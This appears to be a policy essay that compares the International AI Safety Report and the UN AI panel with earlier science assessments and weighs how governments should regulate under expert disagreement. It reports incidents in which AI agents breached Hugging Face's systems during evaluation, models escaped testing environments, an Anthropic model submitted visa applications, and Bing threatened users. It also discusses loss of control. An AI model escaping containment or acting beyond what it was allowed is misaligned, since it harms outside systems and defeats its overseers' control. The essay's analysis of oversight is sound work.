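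Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates cannot justify a costly policy by themselves. But a government that rejects them still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the available remedies would not work. The forecasts are more useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about than for setting *p*.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which must rely on weak evidence if they act early on AI but may act too late if they wait for strong evidence. Governments faced the same dilemma with CFCs because these chemicals stay in the air for decades, but scientists at least had an agreed chemical mechanism to test.

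The dilemma is less severe for malfunction, because most failures are limited and investigators can learn from them. It is most severe for loss of control, where the decisive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Some of the institute's forecasters expect smaller disasters to serve as warnings that lead governments to impose protections in time. Others think rapid progress would leave too little time to respond.

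Druzin and colleagues would resolve the dilemma with the precautionary principle. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because the harm would be irreversible. However, a government with a duty to act must still work out which action would be effective, and a poorly chosen rule could be costly without making anyone safer.

### What a government should know before it regulates

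In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. They also proposed a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions in society. Such a blueprint could stop people from raising the standard of proof each time new evidence appears, as defenders of leaded petrol did.

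*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good safety record can mislead when disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

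Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco and climate change, where industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. These precedents show that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong about AI, since a company facing a false alarm would ask for evidence too. Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies. Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties do not refute the article's argument.

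More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a type of model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register their most advanced models, assess risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these cost less and produce evidence. European governments made a similar choice on acid rain when they funded shared monitoring before agreeing to cut emissions.

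Process rules have drawbacks too. Companies must spend time on paperwork, and the information in it could lead to stricter regulation or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that they did not say what regulators should do about these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that people on both sides of the normal-technology debate support. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for the US federal government to take concrete action.

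The sharpest remaining disagreement is over restricting the release of AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan say such restrictions would burden companies and legitimate users for harms that others might cause, and would gain only a few months before rivals caught up. They would rather see money spent on stronger computer security and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Supporters of restrictions can reply that a few months may be valuable if defenders use them to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for some forms of testing before release.

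Governments may act before experts agree. In the survey that ended on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.

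## The two international assessments of AI

Governments have asked for two international assessments of AI while experts are still divided over its largest risks. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit in Britain in 2023, and one scientist makes the final decisions about its text. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, and the panel's 40 members are jointly responsible for that report.

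Some of the same people have worked on both assessments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. At least four other members of the UN panel have written for the Safety Report or advised it: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

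### A chair with the last word

In November 2023 the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks of the most capable AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it and provided a secretariat at its AI Safety Institute.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for writing the assessment. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Countries that attended the summit each nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice to comment on drafts. The chair decides the scope and final wording without needing government approval, whereas governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries line by line.

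This arrangement is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible. It also gives a lot of power to one person with strong views. The rules partly limit that power by requiring each report to explain where experts disagree and why, and by ruling out policy recommendations. Bengio has also recruited people who disagree with him. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper among the writers and Arvind Narayanan among the senior advisers. The team therefore includes the leading advocates of treating AI as a normal technology, and people from both sides of the argument about how much evidence a regulator needs.

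Some of the governments' nominees are officials rather than independent scientists. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists officials from the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office and several national ministries. Under the rules, the nominees can argue for changes but cannot insist on them.

### Seoighe's dissent

Nominees who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee.

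Seoighe objected in his first entry that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He thought the language could make the future look bleak "no matter what steps are taken", which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In his second entry, he asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the supply of information. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission.

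Neither entry disputed a scientific finding, although Bengio wrote in the same report that on many important questions the field was "far from having a consensus view". One reason may be that the rules offer the page only to the nominees, not to the writers and senior advisers, who are more likely to dispute a technical claim. The page also contains no reply from Bengio, so readers could not compare the objection with his answer.

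The objections seem to have had some effect. In January 2025, Seoighe said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that Ireland had raised the issue of fundamental rights in earlier drafts and that the team had dealt with it in later versions. Susan Leavy, an Irish specialist in AI ethics, had joined the project. Seoighe also summed up the report's purpose with the question "what can go wrong?", which suggests he had come to accept its focus on risk.

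The full reports of January 2025 and February 2026 have no "Differing views" page. The option to record differing views remained, since the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still describes it. Perhaps every nominee was satisfied, or perhaps some had doubts but did not want to name their country as a dissenter, as often happens at the IPCC. Neither report states whether anyone asked to register a dissent.

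The 2025 report instead states generally that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The conclusion adds that some experts think the worst risks are decades away, while others think AI could cause severe public dangers within a few years. This disagreement matters a great deal to a government deciding how urgently to act, but the conclusion doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view or what evidence might change their minds.

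In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to show a range of possible outcomes. They judge that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

They also narrowed the subject to risks from the most advanced systems, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They expected the UN panel to help cover such concerns. Bias and privacy are closely related to the rights Seoighe had wanted the report to protect, so dropping them partly reversed what Ireland had gained.

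The United States nominated a Commerce Department official for the first two reports but is not among the 29 countries listed in the third. Its absence may make the report easier for the US government to ignore, even though American companies build many of the leading models. The absence doesn't make the science less credible, and Americans still helped write and review the report.

### Companies become reviewers

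Bengio excluded representatives of private companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the advisory panel worked for Sony. He recognised that companies were responsible for most recent advances in AI and did some of the research on its risks, so he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition.

By January 2025, 14 companies had reviewed the full report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 report had 18 industry reviewers, now including OpenAI but not Zhipu. Dozens of civil society groups have also reviewed drafts.

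The UK government describes the 2025 report as free of any "industry or government influence over the content". On the same page, it calls the companies' input valuable and says the chair and writers included feedback where needed. These statements cannot both be literally true, because feedback that changes a text has influenced it. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that companies could comment but independent writers decided how to respond. Commenting is a much smaller role than industry scientists had on the 1972 panel on lead.

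The reference lists in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Safety Report also use an asterisk to mark any work that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. Readers can therefore see when a claim about a model's safety depends on the company that made it.

Some critics thought the 2025 report shared the industry's outlook in another way. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the report's chapter on reducing risk, "Technical approaches to risk management", deals mainly with technical fixes, and that a reliable system is not necessarily a safe one. For example, face recognition software that never makes a mistake could be very useful to a stalker. The equivalent chapter in the 2026 edition also covers institutions and how society can withstand shocks, which answers part of the criticism, whether or not the criticism prompted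 the change.

### Overtaken before publication

The first full report was finished on 5 December 2024 and was already out of date when it came out less than eight weeks later. By then, OpenAI had released test results showing that its new model, o3, beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the risks were assessed.

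A note from the chair was a stopgap, because nobody had time to work out what the new results meant for each risk. Bengio therefore introduced short reports called Key Updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), came out in October 2025. It explained that important changes could happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly publication, and covered new abilities and what they meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight of AI. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), dated 25 November, covers technical safeguards and risk management.

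Both updates came late in the year, so for about eight months after January 2025 governments had only the original report and Bengio's note. The 2026 edition went out of date just as quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If METR's figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos uses a similar standard, the best agent could complete tasks about six times as long by June.

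### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist, and the Assembly appointed 40 people for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They can also publish thematic briefs on urgent subjects.

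The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments met in Geneva five days later. Its main text covers seven subjects in fewer than 40 pages, including farming, health, human rights and security. The panel mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's abilities. Like the Safety Report, the *Preliminary Report* tells governments that they face an evidence dilemma.

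The UN panel gives more space to benefits than the Safety Report does. It describes how millions of researchers use AI predictions of protein structures and how health workers in poor areas use tools in local languages. It also gives more attention to inequality, citing estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent.

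### What "broad consensus" can hide

The panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. According to a disclaimer in the report, the content represents "a broad consensus among its members", and nobody has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning not unanimous.

That statement is compatible with very different levels of agreement. Suppose a report contains 50 findings and each of the 40 members rejects five of them. Everyone accepts 90 per cent of the report and can honestly affirm broad agreement. If the 200 rejections are spread evenly, only four members reject each finding. But if they all fall on the same ten findings, half the panel rejects each of those ten, and those are probably the disputes governments most need to know about.

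The report's opening pages contain a likely example. The panel states that AI "is not simply another emerging technology", and that it has cut the time new technology takes to spread from decades to months. It cites ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this argument, because trying a chatbot is much quicker than reorganising work around it. The panel may be right, but it doesn't mention in that passage that other experts disagree.

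Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has smoothed over disagreement when its job is to make disagreement visible. They expect 40 experts from many disciplines and regions to disagree. They want the panel to publish what it counts as consensus, how it treats minority positions and how it decides when members are divided. They also ask for calibrated language like the IPCC's. In its report's summary, for instance, the panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the probability at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in three could both accept that sentence.

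One could defend the disclaimer as what Beatty and Moore call "deliberative acceptance", which allows for private disagreement. But deliberative acceptance requires that the minority get a fair hearing, and outsiders cannot judge whether it did because the panel has not published any minority view.

In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed a different design from the one the UN adopted. The report would include notes of dissenting opinions, and an Advisory Council would approve it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. Readers would have known the minimum level of support for the text. However, the council could also have changed the wording by a two-thirds vote to win political support. The UN's design protects the scientists better from that pressure, but gives readers less information about how far the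 scientists agreed.

The panel also had little time, because the General Assembly passed the resolution establishing it only ten months before the report came out, and the members still had to be chosen. They call the report preliminary and promise to revise it. A short first report could reasonably concentrate on what most members accept, but that will be harder to justify in the next one, due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

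### Whose evidence, and whose interests?

Tucker and colleagues find a second inconsistency. The panel warns that AI developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its account of AI's abilities relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Tucker and colleagues cite as an example the panel's estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

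METR, which produces the best-known measurements of this kind, tests AI models but does not sell them, so this is not their best example. The width of the estimate matters more, because a government would prepare differently for the slow end than for the fast end. After two years, doubling every seven months would make the tasks about 11 times as long, while doubling every four months would make them 64 times as long.

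The broader criticism is sound, though any panel would find it hard to avoid using developers' evidence because companies hold so much of it. The panel could at least label this evidence, as the Safety Report does with asterisks. Its reference list includes company publications but doesn't mark them.

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and says much less about the inequality and everyday harms that existing systems cause. The report only partly supports this criticism, because three of its eight main findings concern the concentration of AI or unequal access to it, and another concerns human rights. They have a stronger case when they ask how the panel chose and ranked its topics, because the panel has not explained this.

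The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the panel, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The report does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. It lists members' countries but not their employers, so readers cannot tell from the list which members work for technology firms. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence, but other scientific bodies ask for more disclosure. The European Medicines Agency, for example, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

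The critics disclose connections of their own in the article, and these don't weaken their argument. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

Some of these gaps go back to the panel's creation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how it would set its own rules. Oweke adds that they wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, preferring to draw on several agencies.

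The eventual arrangement is a compromise that favours the office. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September press release, explains that the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The secretariat's work includes "substantive support" when the panel asks for it. Tucker and colleagues want a strict separation between the secretariat and the scientists, because the office has its own policy agenda. Gill has also been the UN's nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, which is another link between the two assessments.

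According to the press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the findings, so governments cannot edit the panel's conclusions. This answers one of the critics' main questions. The press release gives no information about how members settle disagreements or what financial interests they have.

### A brief about one incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel's first thematic brief covered the breach, and the panel released an unedited version on 21 September. The panel produced the brief in a few months at most, so it can respond to events much faster than its annual reports would allow.

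The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the lack of a firm prediction as evidence that people will stay in control. Similarly, the IPCC's 2021 report neither forecast nor ruled out a very large rise in sea level.

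The panel offers two explanations of the incident. The more straightforward one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards are improving more slowly than AI. The more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended. Better security might be enough if the first explanation is complete. If the second is also true, developers would need to change how they train agents, since a more capable agent might get around better security.

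Scientists could use research flights to decide between the rival theories of the ozone hole, but both explanations of this incident can be true, and one incident is not enough to determine how much each contributed. The panel therefore cites wider research on AI agents to support the second explanation, and Bengio argued that unintended goals had been observed in other cases too.

The press release is more dramatic than the carefully structured brief. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one breach that people stopped. The panel is right that stopping one breach proves little, but one breach is equally weak evidence of how often breaches will happen. NAPAP's experience with acid rain suggests that journalists and politicians will remember the summary better than the analysis behind it.

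The panel also depends on OpenAI and Hugging Face for much of its information about the breach, because it has no power to demand their records. That makes it particularly important to distinguish what investigators have confirmed independently from what the companies have reported.

### Six design choices

The table scores both bodies on the design choices that shaped earlier panels. "Good" means the design avoids the main problems those panels had, and "weak" means it repeats one of them.

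| Choice | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | Mixed: the chair, with advice from governments' nominees | Mixed: the General Assembly sets the field; the panel has not explained how it picks topics |
| Who selects members? | Mixed: the chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | Good: the Secretary-General makes a shortlist and the General Assembly appoints |
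| Do industry experts take part? | Good: AI companies comment on drafts but do not write them | Weak: members' interests are not public |
| Who approves the summary? | Good: the chair, with no government veto | Good: the members, with no UN review |
| How does it state uncertainty? | Mixed: in ordinary words, with scenarios and forecasts in 2026 | Weak: in ordinary words, with a general claim of broad consensus |
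| How often does it report? | Good: about once a year, with two updates in 2025 | Good: every year, with briefs in between |

Both bodies get only a mixed score for their questions, partly because neither gives prominence to the cost of remedies. The Safety Report's three core questions are what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can reduce them. The UN panel's seven subjects include economics and governance, but not the price of particular safeguards. NAPAP also neglected cost, so it could tell Congress little about which controls were worth the money.

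## How to build an AI risk assessment when experts disagree

AI differs from lead, CFCs and sulphur in five ways that limit what the older cases can teach the designers of a panel.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers who disagreed about lead could still measure it in blood. AI has no single agreed measure of danger. Some governments have used the amount of computing power used to train a model. A 2023 American order, since revoked, required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that researchers are divided over such thresholds. Some support them, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside better indicators. The lack of an agreed measure weakens the lesson that a rule can work as an experiment.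 After refiners reduced the lead in petrol, everyone knew what to measure, but a rule on AI could succeed or fail without changing any agreed figure.

AI also changes much faster than the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol's panels had to report at least every four years. At the pace the UN panel estimates, the software tasks that AI agents can complete would become more than 100 times as long in four years. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* took more than a year to write and was still useful when it came out, but a volume on AI that took as long might not be.

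AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI risk. Scientists could collect stratospheric air or lake mud without a manufacturer's permission, but they cannot test a model that a company keeps for its own use. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design fault could help someone sue them. Independent measurement, which exposed the errors in Kehoe's work, is therefore harder to arrange for AI.

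Companies that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, but general-purpose AI has no obvious safer substitute that does everything it does. The success of the Montreal technology panel is therefore weak evidence that a similar panel could make strict AI rules affordable. Sulphur scrubbers are a closer parallel, because power stations kept running after companies fitted them. But engineers knew that scrubbers worked, whereas experts disagree about what would prevent a loss of control over AI.

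Rivalry between states makes Europe's shared monitoring network a weaker model for AI. Governments had little to gain by hiding where their sulphur fell, but many see AI as a source of military and economic power. Rival states can still cooperate, as Cold War opponents did when they signed the air pollution convention, partly because the subject seemed politically safe. Agreeing on a definition of a serious AI incident might be a similarly safe place to start.

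### Six features worth copying

An assessment should start from a few narrow questions that experts write with the officials who will use the answers. "If an agent escapes from a test, how likely is its developer to notice and stop it within an hour?" is specific enough to study, while "How dangerous is AI?" is too broad. The British and Scandinavian academies took this approach when they asked what a given cut in sulphur would achieve. For AI, Bommasani suggests asking which tests of models measure what they are supposed to, and how a law should determine which developers it covers. But officials may ask only about dangers they already recognise. NAPAP concentrated on lakes and forests and hardly studied the fine particles that turned out to matter most. A panel could reduce this problem by reserving part of each report for questions its members choose.

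Separate panels should assess the hazard and the remedies, as under the Montreal Protocol, with company engineers as full members of the remedy panel only. This separation is harder for AI, because a model's danger depends partly on its safeguards and the same few companies know most about both. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggest a compromise that would keep people with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, but allow up to three members with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. One of these groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, so companies would help judge the hazard. A hazard panel could instead take evidence from companies and assess each model with and without its safeguards. The remedy panel would then estimate what the safeguards cost.

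Members should also give individual estimates before and after they discuss a question. Hulme thinks such estimates would have suited the 2007 dispute over sea level. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to use, and asking 40 people instead of one does not make them reliable. A panel could ask mainly about events in the next year or two, such as how many serious incidents companies will report. Members would then build a record that outsiders could check, although someone who predicts incidents well may still be wrong about catastrophes.

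A member who still disagrees should be able to publish a signed minority statement beside the majority's reply. Each side should say what evidence would change its mind. Krug's theory about forest soils was useful in this respect because dated lake mud could contradict it. Patterson's 1980 chapter would have been stronger if he had proposed an experiment on calcium-dependent enzymes like the one that supported him eight years later.

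Signing a dissent can be dangerous for a scientist whose government punishes criticism, and a government that wants delay can nominate someone who will dissent. Requiring a test helps somewhat against a dissenter who will not accept any evidence, but it does not protect scientists from pressure at home. Morse and colleagues propose that the expert committee describe "all credible positions" in its report, so that nobody has to sign a dissent. Somebody would still have to decide which positions are credible, and the Academy staff who passed over Patterson in 1970 might not have included his.

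Panel members should publicly disclose their interests, including their employers, funding and shares. The EPA lost confidence in the Academy's 1972 lead panel because of its ties to industry. Disclosure can be brief. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes in its list of contributors that one author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. But ties to industry are common. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. A bare list of ties would therefore flag most members, so a panel should also publish amounts and dates.

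Finally, the panel needs a fixed review date. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol urged public research without a deadline, and the research never took place. The members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its controls in the year of their first scheduled review. For AI, Morse and colleagues suggest an annual report, six-month updates from each working group and special reports on urgent topics. But opponents of a rule can use any scheduled report as a reason to wait, as they did while NAPAP was running. The Montreal negotiators avoided this by adopting controls that stayed in force unless a later decision changed them.

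### One disagreement written three ways

Suppose a panel of 20 experts estimates the chance that AI agents will cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion in the next ten years. Half say 0.1 per cent and half say 20 per cent. The mean is about 10 per cent, which none of the experts gave as an estimate.

A regulator is considering several safeguards, each of which would cut the risk by a tenth. On average, each would prevent $100 million of harm if the lower estimate is right and $20 billion if the higher one is. Using the mean of the two estimates, each would prevent about $10 billion.

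| The panel's finding | What a regulator could do | What the finding leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean:** "The chance is about 10 per cent." | Adopt any safeguard that costs less than about $10 billion | The disagreement |
| **Range:** "Estimates run from 0.1 to 20 per cent." | Adopt safeguards below $100 million and reject those above $20 billion | How many members hold each view, and why |
| **Split by crux:** "Half say 0.1 per cent because they expect developers to be able to stop a runaway agent. Half say 20 per cent because they do not." | Do either of the above, or first pay for a test of whether developers can stop one | Any other reasons for the disagreement |

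The mean is a reasonable figure to use if the regulator must decide today and has no grounds for trusting one group more than the other. However, the figure depends on the method of averaging. The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, is only 1.4 per cent. A safeguard costing $5 billion would be worthwhile at 10 per cent but not at 1.4 per cent.

The range shows which safeguards make sense whichever group is right, but it does not help decide whether to adopt safeguards that cost between $100 million and $20 billion. It would also be the same if 19 members said 0.1 per cent and only one said 20 per cent, although the mean would then be about 1 per cent.

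Splitting the finding by crux lets the regulator calculate how much further research is worth. Adopting the $5 billion safeguard immediately would bring an average net benefit of about $5 billion. Suppose each group is equally likely to be right, and a quick test could show for certain which one is. If the higher estimate is right, the regulator adopts the safeguard for a net gain of $15 billion. If the lower one is right, the regulator skips it and gains nothing. The average gain with the test is $7.5 billion, so the test is worth up to about $2.5 billion.

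Real tests are rarely so decisive. In the 2023 forecasting project, the most useful crux would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. If the test in this example could move the mean only to 9 or 11 per cent, the regulator would adopt the $5 billion safeguard whatever the result.

A panel that reported only what all 20 members accept would say the chance is at least 0.1 per cent. This matters particularly for AI because, as Bommasani notes, experts disagree most about extreme risks.

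### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can make companies report incidents, disclose how they manage risk and let outsiders check their claims. Casper and colleagues listed 15 such rules and, in February 2025, compared them with the laws of seven jurisdictions. The European Union had nine in full, including incident reporting, internal risk assessments and monitoring after release, and another five in part. The United States had only one in full, a government AI institute. None of the seven fully required independent outsiders to assess the most advanced models.

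The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Bommasani points out that researchers have not agreed on what that is, so regulators may find this requirement hard to enforce.

California's main law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, large developers must publish a yearly framework for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, developers of the most advanced systems must also publish a report on its abilities, limits and risk assessments, and state whether outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering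 it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 makes companies disclose their intentions without verifying that they are safe. Two newer California laws address part of this gap. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will make AI auditors register and meet independence standards from 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

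In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down, arguing that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence. In November 2026 his administration recommended mandatory independent testing and giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. These are still recommendations, but they suggest that records of incidents can change a politician's mind before experts agree about the risk of catastrophe.

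The federal government relies on voluntary pledges. In October 2026 a White House task force warned AI companies not to delay reporting incidents. A State Department spokesman had said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force also planned a reporting system and asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk, but it discussed no new rules (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

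In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted deadlines for carrying out an accord they had signed in September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December 2026 published by The Jerusalem Post, gives the terms. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

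| | EU AI Act | California law | White House deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Required | Required, normally within 15 days | Not covered; the task force plans a separate reporting system |
| Disclosure | Required, but only partly public | Yearly framework, and a report before release | Plan for internal controls |
| Outside audits | Partly required in February 2025 | Voluntary | Each company to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

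A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too many problems. Britain's electricity and coal boards avoided a similar problem when they funded research on acid lakes but left control of it to national academies. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors.

An assessment panel also needs to see what companies report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, partly to protect trade secrets and public safety. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as possible recipients, but not an international panel. California could publish the number of incidents of each type without naming the companies or revealing how to repeat an attack.

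### What the data could settle

Incident data could show whether failures are becoming more common, but only if companies also report how much they use their agents. Suppose they report 20 escapes from testing in one year and 40 in the next. If test runs rose from 10 million to 40 million, the rate halved, from two escapes per million runs to one. Without the number of runs, the same reports would look like evidence of growing danger. A new reporting law can also raise the count simply by making companies disclose incidents they used to keep private.

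Audits could settle narrower disputes, such as whether a company's shutdown procedure works or whether its published account of a test matches its internal records. They could also show what safeguards cost. If companies using different controls reported their results in the same format, researchers could compare failure rates.

None of this would establish the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 3,000 failures. The data also could not show whether small failures lead to large ones, or how a much more capable model would behave. Sceptics and worried experts could accept every figure and still disagree about what will happen after 2030.

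Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on more modest grounds, as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better rules. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report written for the state. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The approach works only if officials have the staff and access to verify what companies disclose, and verification is weak in California because audits aren't mandatory.

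### Who should run the assessment?

Researchers have proposed three different arrangements. Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a joint paper from Carnegie and Oxford, recommended two tracks. The UN would lead a slower process that covered AI broadly and involved its member states. An independent group would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* explains that this group would rely on academic expertise and supply material to the UN.

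The current arrangement looks much like this plan, with the International AI Safety Report as the fast track, but the two tracks now move at similar speeds. The division by subject has held up better, although the UN panel's first brief was about loss of control, a central concern of the Safety Report.

Bommasani thinks parallel bodies are useful for collecting evidence but can damage consensus, because separate groups may reach different conclusions. Watson had a similar worry about the many ozone assessments. The Safety Report and the UN panel share some members, which makes them less likely to diverge but also limits how well they can check each other's work.

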